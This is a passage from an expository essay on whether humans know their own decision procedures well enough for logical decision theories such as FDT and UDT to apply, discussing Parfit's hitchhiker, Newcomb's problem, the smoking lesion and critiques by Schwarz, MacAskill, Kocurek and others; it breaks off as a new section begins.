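# Do humans count as self-aware agents in the sense that logical decision theories require?

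## What logical decision theories ask of an agent

Logical decision theories (LDT) are a recent family of theories about how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. An agent that follows one of them chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure, the process that turns its situation, beliefs and aims into a choice. It takes into account every place where that procedure runs or where someone has modelled it. In their standard form, these theories assume that the agent knows its own procedure. People only partly know theirs, so it is an open question whether the theories apply to people at all, or only to idealised reasoners and computer programs.

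Much of the argument relies on a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert and close to death. The only driver for miles is selfish and very good at reading faces. He will take her to town if she will give him $1,000 when they arrive, though he will have no way to make her pay. The traveller is selfish too, and once she is safely in town, paying will only cost her money. If she knows in the desert that she will refuse to pay, the driver will see it in her face and leave her there.

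The philosopher Derek Parfit told a milder story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down at midnight, and he promises a passing stranger "a great reward" for a lift home. The worst that can happen is a night in the desert. Parfit stipulates that he is "transparent", so he blushes or his tone of voice changes whenever he lies, and "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Since paying after the ride would be worse for him, he knows that he would break his promise, and so does the stranger.

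Parfit thinks the stranded driver could not simply decide, while in the desert, to keep his word: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The driver could decide this only if he believed that he would not always be someone who is never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. Parfit concludes that the driver would be better off with a trustworthy disposition, but that paying would still be irrational by the standard of self-interest.

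Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the case its present form. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), he made the traveller's life the stake, set the price at $100, and made the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on microexpressions, very brief facial movements that supposedly betray a concealed emotion. He also attributed the traveller's transparency to the driver's skill at detecting lies, whereas Parfit had treated it as a trait of the promisor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) raised the price to $1,000, valued the traveller's life at $1,000,000, and let the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

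Such cases derive from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. By the time the agent chooses, the contents can no longer change. Nozick gave no percentage. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor and that both of his boxes were opaque.

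### How the three theories score an act

Three kinds of theory compete over these problems. In all three, the agent works out the expected utility of each act, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the act with the highest expected utility. The theories disagree about what "the probability of a state *if* one performs an act" means, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* raises.

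In evidential decision theory (EDT), "if" means "given the news that". Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, gives the rule as choosing the act that would be the best news one could receive about one's own action. Yudkowsky and Soares write it this way:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a\big)$$

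Here *P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for what she has observed, *a* for a possible act and *V* for the value of the outcome. The expression gives the act with the highest expected value, given her observations and that she does *a*. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

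In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent ranks acts by what they would cause. *Causal decision theories*, an introductory overview, describes the method as imagining the universe at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward.

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

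The new letter *G* is a graph of what causes what. The operator "do" sets the act to *a* directly, updates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged, including the contents of the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that this box is full, taking only that box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both, the predictor foresees it, and she usually leaves with $1,000.

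Functional decision theory (FDT), due to Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-known logical decision theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had already represented the decision-maker as a computational process, and FDT keeps that idea. The agent performs the same kind of surgery as in CDT, but on a different spot:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

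The agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, given these inputs, had a different output, rather than what would follow if her body moved differently. The graph *G* must now record logical as well as causal connections, and the predictor's forecast is downstream of the procedure because the predictor modelled the procedure. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

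EDT and FDT give different answers once the traveller reaches town. A follower of EDT can see that she has been rescued and holds that observation fixed. Given that, paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer, so she refuses. A follower of CDT also refuses, because nothing she does in town can put her back in the desert. Both can work this out in advance, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and both die. A follower of FDT pays, because she considers what would follow from each answer her decision procedure could give. If it answered "refuse", the driver would have foreseen this and she would have died, at a cost of $1,000,000. If it answered "pay", she would be alive and $1,000 poorer. The difference between these outcomes is smaller if the driver makes mistakes.

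The same split appears in Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker's problem in another form, yet many people want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one possible reason is moral, since refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. People who would pay may therefore be responding to gratitude or honour, and LDT may have little to do with their choice.

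### Two calculators

FDT requires that a forecast depend, in some sense, on the choice it forecasts, even though the forecast comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators, each computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator influences the other. They agree because they compute the same function, and they would agree even if they were on different planets and their makers had never met.

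Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events when both would differ if the output of the same procedure differed. Ordinary causation is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would write something else if the display were different. Coincidence does not qualify. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. The relation can hold despite some error. A cosmic ray might flip a digit in one calculator, but its display would still be good evidence of what the other displays.

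Under FDT, even a strong correlation between an agent's choice and an outcome is no reason to choose differently unless the outcome depends on her decision procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her and does not respond to what she would decide, so her risk of cancer stays the same when she imagines her procedure giving a different output. FDT treats Newcomb's problem differently only because the predictor built an accurate model of the agent and acted on it. How FDT treats an observer of human beings therefore depends on whether that observer is more like the predictor or the lesion.

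Advocates of LDT also apply the idea to ordinary people. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* uses voting as an example. One vote almost never decides a large election, but a voter may belong to a group of people who weigh the same considerations in much the same way and so mostly reach the same answer. On this account, she should ask whether it is worth it for all of them to vote. The people in the group are not exact copies of each other, so the argument needs a standard for "similar enough", which was unnecessary for the calculators because they are exact.

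The theory also requires an agent to imagine logical impossibilities. A fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 can only be 7336, yet the agent must consider what would follow from other outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, but they call the difficulty technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people can notice when somebody is predicting them and think about what that implies. These examples are decent evidence that people have workable habits for such reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they know the procedure whose output they are varying.

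A critic may object that the traveller in town is plainly alive, so it is delusional for her to consider having died. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* replies that no alternative worlds exist for her to be wrong about. People imagine what would have happened in order to choose, and a follower of LDT does this differently, without believing that her payment *causes* the rescue.

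### One procedure, twice in one head

According to Arbital, the counterparts of the two calculators in the hitchhiker's case are two computations inside the traveller. In town, she works out whether to pay. In the desert, when the driver asks, she works out what she will do in town, so she runs the same procedure on the same question. The result is her self-forecast, her expectation of what she will later choose. The driver does not run this procedure and may know nothing about how she thinks, but the forecast shows in her expression, and he acts on what he sees.

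Defenders of CDT can object that an ideal agent would control her face and show the driver whatever helped her. Arbital's imagined defender of LDT grants that a perfect deceiver would escape the problem, but says that he is not one. As long as people cannot hide their expectations or talk themselves into false ones, what they will later do is connected to what the driver sees, and a theory of choice should be able to handle that connection.

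The driver's prediction also depends on the traveller knowing what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this when they describe the agents as "smart enough to know what they would do" in town. Suppose the traveller sincerely expects to pay and her face shows it, so the driver takes her to town, where she finds that she would rather keep the money. The driver read her face correctly and still lost $1,000, because her forecast was a hopeful guess made in the desert and a different process produced her decision in town. Newcomb's predictor could avoid this problem by studying the agent directly, but a driver who reads faces has to rely on the agent's opinion of herself.

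### Where self-knowledge enters the formula

In the formula for FDT, "FDT" appears on both sides of the equals sign. On the left, it is the calculation the agent is carrying out. On the right, with its inputs underlined, it is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the output of that calculation. The agent's model must therefore include a description of the procedure that uses the model.

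This is harmless for a computer program, although it looks circular. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to construct programs that contain and use accurate descriptions of themselves. The technique, called quining, splits the program into quoted text and instructions that use the text twice, once as a quotation and once as instructions. With the right text, the result describes the whole program, including the quotation. The theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but not that any particular agent, such as a person, is one of them.

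The agent also does not need to know in advance what the procedure will output. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, much as a student can write "let *n* be the sum" before adding the numbers. She must know what the procedure is, but she learns its output by running it.

She also needs the graph, which has to show what depends on the procedure's output, such as the driver's judgement, and what doesn't, such as the lesion's effects. Researchers have good methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nothing comparable exists for subjunctive dependence, and that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. So even an agent who understands her own procedure perfectly could go wrong by misjudging who is modelling her, or how well.

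In Arbital's slightly different formulation of the theory, the procedure *Q* selects a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might meet, and then follows it in the situation at hand. The traveller and driver are then both concerned with a single rule, "if I reach town, I pay". This formulation is still self-referential. Arbital explicitly assumes that *Q* knows its own formula, and notes that a version for agents who only partly know theirs has yet to be worked out.

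The principle sounds less demanding in ordinary words. Yudkowsky and Soares's model agent, Fiona, reasons that "if this very decision procedure outputs *onebox*", the box is probably full. A person can think "this very decision procedure" without being able to describe it, just as she can say "this headache" without knowing any neurology. Much of the disagreement is about whether this kind of pointing can substitute for a description.

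### Four conditions in one phrase

A self-aware agent, in this debate, is an agent with a sufficiently accurate model of its own decision procedure. The phrase tends to run together four conditions that an agent can meet separately:

- The agent has a decision procedure that responds to reasons, so that other beliefs or aims would have led to another choice.
- Others can model the agent well enough to forecast what it will choose.
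- The agent knows its own procedure.
- The agent can settle the procedure's output by deliberating.

Arbital's example of an opponent not worth cooperating with is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock is very easy to predict, but it doesn't respond to reasons. People can also be predictable to others while having little self-knowledge, like a man whose friends always know what he will order but who couldn't explain how he chooses.

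The hardest distinction to maintain is between knowing one's decision procedure and determining its output. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, imagines a woman named Rachel who takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem. She responds to reasons, the predictor has modelled her correctly, and she knows exactly what type of person she is. She thinks her type was fixed before she chose, so she might as well take the money. Arbital replies that Rachel's procedure is computing its answer as she chooses, and that she controls her type as much as anyone controls an act. Drescher argues similarly that a person who raises a hand today determines whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up, yet nobody concludes that the person was powerless to keep it down.

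Parfit's traveller is in Rachel's position. He knows that he will not pay, and this knowledge leaves him nothing to decide. A follower of LDT instead decides what to do in town, and she knows what she will do there because she has decided it. Each description can be accurate for different people. Someone who has seen himself break every promise of this kind has evidence about his decision procedure that a new resolution in the desert does not cancel.

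None of the four conditions requires consciousness. Arbital's examples include short computer programs that play games against one another, and the programs need only be able to play games or output decisions. A person's rich inner life does not show that she knows her own decision procedure, which is one of the conditions.

There are three views of the human case. Some hold that people understand their own decision procedures too poorly for logical decision theories, at least in their standard form, to apply to them. Others hold that partial predictability is enough, because a traveller whose face reveals even a little about her later choice already has a reason to take that into account when she chooses. A third view is that the human examples don't require a new theory, since conscience and character explain both why people keep their promises to drivers and why drivers believe them.

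## The case that people do not know themselves well enough

The strictest of the three views starts from a concession by Yudkowsky, one of FDT's inventors. In an example in Arbital's introduction for philosophers, he writes that FDT "is not always a good descriptive theory of human behavior". The problem is that FDT assumes an agent knows its own formula, and no human does.

On the strict view, a person trying to follow FDT has to determine the output of a procedure, and work out everything that depends on that output, without being able to say which procedure it is. This could be only a psychological limitation, like being bad at long division, where the rules fix the right answer even if people often get it wrong. But someone struggling with long division at least has the numbers in front of her, while the person trying to follow FDT is missing part of the problem she has to solve.

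### An assumption that suits machines

The assumption is natural when the agent is a computer program. Wei Dai, a programmer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, *S*, and to a string, *X*, that records all its memories and sensory data. The AI must return another string, *Y*, as its decision.

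Dai's agent treats the world as a large program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. It looks for every place in that program that calls *S* on the input *X*. For each possible output *Y*, it works out how the world would run if *S* returned *Y*, and it returns the *Y* whose results it prefers. It also counts places where the world runs a different subroutine logically tied to *S*, such as one that always gives the same output.

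In one of Dai's examples, a coin has landed heads and the agent must decide whether to hand over $100. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have received $10,000, provided a predictor expected it to pay on heads. The agent reads the predictor's code to see how closely the prediction follows *S*. If the prediction is perfect, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. If the prediction has nothing to do with *S*, paying loses $100. The agent can tell these situations apart because it has both pieces of code and can compare them.

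Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* later listed what people should do instead as the sixth of seven unsolved problems. For an agent with its own source code, whether another agent's choice is tied to its own is a well-defined mathematical problem, even if a hard one, but people have no source code to put into the problem. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

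*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which police have arrested a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. A follower of functional decision theory stays silent if the clone runs the same decision procedure, because both will then make the same choice.

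Twinky cannot check this as Dai's program would. She knows that she and her clone have the same genes, and perhaps that they have usually agreed in the past. From this she can forecast that if she stays silent, her clone probably will too. A follower of EDT would reason from that forecast, but a follower of FDT disregards a correlation unless it comes from a shared procedure or a model of one. Because Twinky does not know her own procedure, she can see that the two choices go together but has no direct way to see why, so she lacks what FDT uses to tell a real dependence from a mere correlation. I find no stronger argument for the strict view in this literature.

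A commenter on Dai's list suggested two possible solutions. People may have something like unconscious access to their source code, since they seem to have an intuitive idea of what kind of mind would count as "you", or a future theory might let an agent be uncertain about its own code. Dai still considered most of his problems far from solved. Twinky would probably rely on an intuitive sense of which minds resemble her own, but she could not say whether it identifies minds that use the same decision procedure or only minds that are broadly similar.

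### The cat and the parasite

Yudkowsky made his concession while discussing a problem similar to the smoking lesion. In this problem, toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats carry, makes infected people fonder of cats. Scientists once believed this, though according to Arbital the finding may not have replicated. You meet a cute cat that a vet has certified free of the parasite. If you pet it, an observer will think you 10% more likely to be infected already. The theories divide as they do over smoking, so a follower of EDT leaves the cat alone, while followers of CDT and FDT pet it.

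The cat example is hard to keep consistent once the agents know their own procedures. If everyone follows FDT and pets the cat, petting is no longer correlated with infection. One could restore the correlation by supposing that the infection slightly changes what each agent wants. But an agent that knows its own procedure also knows what it wants, so it has drawn the conclusion about its health before it meets the cat.

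Suppose half of all people would pet the cat, and that 20% of those who would are infected, compared with 10% of the rest. Someone who has no idea which group she belongs to puts her risk at 15%. Her estimate rises to 20% if she finds herself petting the cat and falls to 10% if she walks away. An ideal agent, which knows its own procedure, already knows which group it belongs to, so it puts its risk at 20% or 10% before it acts, and its behaviour doesn't change that estimate.

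Arbital repairs the example by keeping the two frequencies and changing the story. Omega, the predictor in many of these puzzles, announces that in this sample the types of agent who pet the cat happen to have a 20% infection rate and the others 10%, "through no fault or virtue of their own". A follower of FDT reasons that if agents like her didn't pet cats, she would miss the pleasure, her risk would stay the same, and Omega would have announced a different statistic. So she pets the cat. FDT can handle this version, but the repair removes the human part of the example, in which an agent discovers her own inclination by acting on it.

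Although the advice is the same in both versions, the gap matters more when one asks where the procedure ends and the parasite begins. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the forum contributor AlephNeil observes that if a lesion makes people choose to smoke, their source code is in some sense "partially written" before they have any control over it. A follower of UDT wipes the slate clean and ignores the supposed correlation, which one commenter thought "seems like cheating". Starting from a clean slate is reasonable for a designer writing a program, but a person has no clean slate. If the parasite has changed what she wants, it has already shaped the procedure she is now using.

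### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT had met a similar difficulty decades earlier. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells developed what is now known as the tickle defence, a reply to cases like the smoking lesion. He argued that a lesion can affect a deliberate choice only through the smoker's beliefs and desires. She feels the craving, the "tickle", before she decides, and the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. Smoking therefore gives her no further evidence of the lesion, and a follower of EDT can smoke.

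The defence works only if she can tell what she wants. Benya Fallenstein, a researcher who worked with Soares, thought that an AI system would meet this condition because it would know its own utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. Fallenstein argued that once the system took this knowledge into account, it would behave correctly in the smoking lesion even under EDT. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* adds that for someone who cannot introspect perfectly, smoking is again evidence of the lesion, and the objection to EDT applies again.

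Advocates of FDT use the smoking lesion problem to argue against EDT, but the example works against EDT only if agents know themselves less well than standard FDT requires. Standard FDT then doesn't describe those agents. If agents do know themselves that well, followers of EDT smoke too, and the two theories agree on the case.

Other examples separate the theories however well the agent knows her own desires. One is the hitchhiker's case, and another is a blackmail case in Arbital, in which an honest and accurate predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or the predictor expects the owner to send $1,000. A follower of EDT pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, but a follower of FDT refuses because her answer has no effect on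 termites and a policy of paying only attracts such letters.

Eells's defence also demands less self-knowledge than FDT. It requires a person to know what she wants and believes when she chooses, while FDT requires her to know the rule that turns those wants and beliefs into a choice. For example, someone can notice a craving without knowing how she weighs cravings against promises.

### Robots that cannot look inward

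In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), the decision theory researcher Abram Demski builds an example to block the tickle defence. Demski first argues that the classic lesion problem is badly posed, for the same reason as the cat case. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others, but if everyone follows EDT and therefore abstains, they don't smoke more.

His replacement has two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers gain 10 points from smoking, and the others lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether it smokes or not. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100 points. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to score its acts. The first part cannot observe the second, so the robot acts on its desires without knowing what they are.

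Each robot also smokes at random on rare occasions. If smoke-lovers never smoked more than that, smoking would reveal nothing about whether a robot was on the list, and a smoke-lover following EDT would gladly smoke. If they smoked much more often, smoking would almost prove that a robot was on the list, and they would stop. By a commenter's formula, smoke-lovers settle at one and a half times the random rate. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with 50% for one that abstains. The additional expected loss of 10 points exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

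This looks like a mistake, since smoking doesn't put anyone on the list. A smoke-lover that follows CDT gains 10 points from smoking in either case, so it smokes. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but he doesn't think they are a particularly bad model of one kind of human ignorance about values.

He also suggests that EDT and CDT would agree for ideal agents who could take account of everything that influences their choices. Real agents can't, and CDT corrects the resulting error by cutting the links that full self-knowledge would have made irrelevant. This counts against the strict view because, if he is right, people's ignorance of themselves is a reason to use a theory based on imagined interventions, such as CDT or FDT.

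A second commenter answered with a case in which CDT does badly. Smoking is worth 10 points to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that he will spare, while abstaining is worth 0. Other robots lose 100 points by smoking. Under CDT, a smoke-lover that thinks it has an even chance of being on the list calculates that smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes it must be on the list. Smoking is then worth 10, so it smokes.

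A third commenter defended CDT by retelling this as the story of a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who doesn't know which she is, and thinks most people are evil, should leave the sword alone. A human might notice a warm feeling at the thought of doing good with it and conclude that she is good, but that feeling is extra information the robots lack. The disagreement is about what an agent may learn about itself while deciding. People fall somewhere between Demski's robots, which learn nothing about themselves until they act, and Yudkowsky's ideal agent, which has nothing left to learn about itself, but neither model determines where.

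### Which procedure does a brain run?

So far the strict view has assumed that there is a fact about a person's decision procedure and that she doesn't know it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) questions whether there is such a fact. He returns to the pair of calculators and makes one of them foreign. It works like an ordinary calculator, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't and leaves it out whenever the ordinary one does.

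If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the foreigners write negative numbers without a sign and positive numbers with one, both machines run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is right, because the two physical processes can be interpreted in several ways.

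Whether a person and a predictor who simulates her run the same algorithm would likewise depend on interpretation. A follower of FDT takes one box if they do and both if they don't. MacAskill also objects that tiny changes in a predictor could reverse the theory's advice, but the calculator argument does not rely on that objection. If the calculator argument succeeds, better introspection would not help, because a person would have no single algorithm to find.

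The calculator example is a weaker objection than it seems. Even under the first interpretation, anyone who knows what one machine displays can work out what the other displays, and Dai's original theory already allowed for subroutines whose outputs are logically related but not identical. MacAskill anticipates this reply and says the same problem affects any account of when two processes are similar or dependent. His better argument is that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states, and there are far too many such mappings. For example, part of the American economy might happen to match the structure of an agent's procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined choosing differently.

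One could rule out most of these mappings by counting only those that would still hold if the inputs had been different. This would exclude a chance match with the economy but keep a working simulation of the agent. But it would not identify a single procedure for a person. Someone who keeps a promise to a driver may be following the rule "keep promises", or "keep promises to people who have helped me", or "keep promises when refusing would be embarrassing". All three rules fit what she did, but they would lead to different actions in other situations.

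A program's text records at least one description of what its designer meant it to do, but a brain comes with no such text. Levinstein and Soares accept in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of FDT needs a theory of when algorithms are similar. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares also locates the relevant algorithm in only a part of the person, which would narrow the search, but he does not say how to recognise that part.

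### Letting the procedure vary

Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, proposed a change that would remove much of the need for self-knowledge. He asks why an agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood about her procedure when she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*". That may be false of her, but it is an ordinary possibility, because there could be agents who choose *A*. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to assume that a follower of FDT is certain she follows it.

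On Schwarz's proposal, "my decision procedure" can pick out a different procedure in each imagined situation, just as "my password" can pick out a different word. Someone whose password is "swordfish" can sensibly ask what would follow if her password were shorter, since she could have picked another one. It makes much less sense to ask what would follow if the word "swordfish" had five letters. Standard FDT is closer to this second question, because the agent fixes on one function and imagines it giving an output it could not give.

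The change would avoid FDT's unsolved problem of how to reason from mathematical falsehoods. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes, when in fact it recommends taking one, would therefore imply both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek develops the proposal in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He argues that the impossible supposition is relevant only to an agent who is certain which function describes her decision-making, and who would stay certain while supposing that the function had a different output. Humans rarely meet this condition. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns her procedure through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a philosopher so convinced by a theory that she is sure she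 would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents with access to their source code might meet it more often.

Kocurek therefore agrees with the strict view about people but draws the opposite conclusion, that their ignorance of their procedures is a reason to use the version of FDT that doesn't require that knowledge. He finds that it arguably still gives the results FDT's advocates want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a case in which Death can foresee where his victim will go. Kocurek prefers CDT, and Schwarz thinks some of FDT's advice is "insane", so neither has an interest in defending the theory.

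The new supposition still needs a rule for what to hold fixed. Suppose the woman with the cat supposes that she is the kind of person who leaves cats alone. If she treats this as evidence about why she would be that kind of person, she will conclude that she is probably healthy, which is how EDT reasons. To avoid this, she has to hold the causes of her character fixed and change only what follows from it. She can do that without knowing her decision procedure, but she needs to know what shaped her character and who has read it.

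Holding those causes fixed creates a problem that does not appear in Kocurek's three cases. A predictor who has studied someone bases the prediction on the kind of person she is, so the prediction changes when she imagines being different, and so does the driver's judgement. But Twinky's clone has not studied Twinky. The two are alike because of a shared origin, which Twinky holds fixed, so supposing that she is the silent kind changes nothing about her clone. She therefore confesses, and a voter loses the argument for voting with her group for the same reason. To justify staying silent, Twinky would have to suppose that she and her clone are both the silent kind. She would need a reason to think that their choices are linked, and whether she has one is Dai's question.

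The revision that causes this loss also removes a result that critics of FDT find strange. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who values existing and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so standard FDT tells him to have them. Under the revised supposition, his father's choice stays fixed whatever he decides, so he no longer gets this advice. The clone's choice stays fixed in the same way when Twinky considers her own.

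### Acting on facts one does not know

In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein observe that people are unsure even of the things that ordinary decision theories use. They argue that a person's credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts available to her are not "luminous", the philosopher Timothy Williamson's word for a condition that an agent can know to hold whenever it does. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of .523924357 and one of .523924358. People who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack find themselves eating another cookie.

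If decision theory did not apply whenever an agent was unsure of these things, they point out, it would not apply to any decision an ordinary person ever made. This is a good general answer to anyone who thinks decision theory requires perfect self-knowledge, but it helps CDT and EDT more than FDT. In CDT and EDT, an agent's credences and utilities determine which act is best, and she needs no beliefs about them, whereas in FDT some of her beliefs are about her own procedure.

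Ignorance of oneself still causes trouble for the ordinary theories. Suppose Jane has a credence of ½ that it will rain, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is not ½ and costs her $1 if it is. By her own estimate the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it. But she is bound to lose $1, because her credence is in fact ½.

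Isaacs and Levinstein's solution is to score acts with the credences Jane would have if she took her actual decision situation as given. That situation consists of her real credences, utilities and available acts. In the simplest setting, where her acts and the state of the world are independent, the rule is:

$$a^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in A}\ \sum_{\omega'} c_{\omega}\big(\omega'\mid D=d(\omega)\big)\,u(a,\omega')$$

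Here ω is the actual world, *c* gives the credences Jane has in it, and *u* is the value of doing *a* in a possible world ω′. The condition *D* = *d*(ω) restricts the sum to worlds where her decision situation is the same as in ω. The usual rule is the same without that condition. The facts about Jane's situation determine which act is right, whether or not she knows them. Isaacs and Levinstein call such theories "self-confident" and offer versions of both CDT and EDT.

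They compare this to building a robot, Hal, who will always be unsure of his own beliefs and desires. His designer cannot give him self-knowledge, but she can program him to act as if he had it. They also apply the idea to a smoker named Susan, who is unsure which of two cigarette brands she prefers and thinks that one of the preferences is associated with a hidden disease. Under ordinary EDT, smoking the brand on offer could be evidence that she has the preference linked to the disease. The self-confident version takes her actual preferences as given, so smoking provides no further evidence about her health. She can therefore work out that she should smoke, as in the tickle defence, but without having to notice a tickle or discover which brand she likes.

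The self-confident rule would also handle Demski's robots. Given that a robot is a smoke-lover, it is on the list whatever it does, so smoking scores −90 and abstaining −100, and it smokes. In the commenter's reversed case, the same condition makes smoking worth 10 under both CDT and EDT. Both examples depend on a robot's uncertainty about its own desires, which the rule ignores.

An obvious objection to self-confident theories is that nobody can follow advice based on facts she doesn't know. A self-confident agent would bet her life, for the chance of winning a nickel, that her decision situation is what it actually is, even while fully expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary theories already lack this kind of guidance. Someone who thinks rain is likely, but doesn't know how likely she thinks it is, can't use her credence as a guide either. The reply is partly right,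 but ordinary theories lose some guidance only in unusual cases, while self-confident theories give it up by design.

Their supporting theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to do at least as well by using the self-confident credences as by using her own. But the proof requires her acts to be independent of the state of the world, and they are not in Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Isaacs and Levinstein maintain that the more accurate credences are still the better ones to act on in those cases, but they have to argue for this separately.

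Extending the idea to FDT would not be simple. If an agent takes her actual procedure and all its inputs as given, its output is also fixed, and she can consider other outputs only by supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz's proposal avoids this problem by letting the procedure vary. One might combine the idea with his proposal by holding the agent's real beliefs and desires fixed and varying only the rule that turns them into a choice. Such a theory would need to separate a person's desires from her way of acting on them, which is hard to do for someone whose fondness for cats was caused by a parasite.

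Even a successful combination would leave the traveller in the desert with a difficulty, because the driver reads her expectations about what she will do. A self-confident rule can make her choice fit facts about herself that she doesn't know, but it doesn't change those expectations. If she is in fact someone who will pay but has no idea whether she will, the driver sees only that she doesn't know.

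## The case that being partly predictable is enough

Soares and Yudkowsky start from the driver rather than the traveller. They think a theory like FDT matters to people because others can partly predict what they will do and act on the prediction. This can happen even to someone who cannot describe her own decision procedure.

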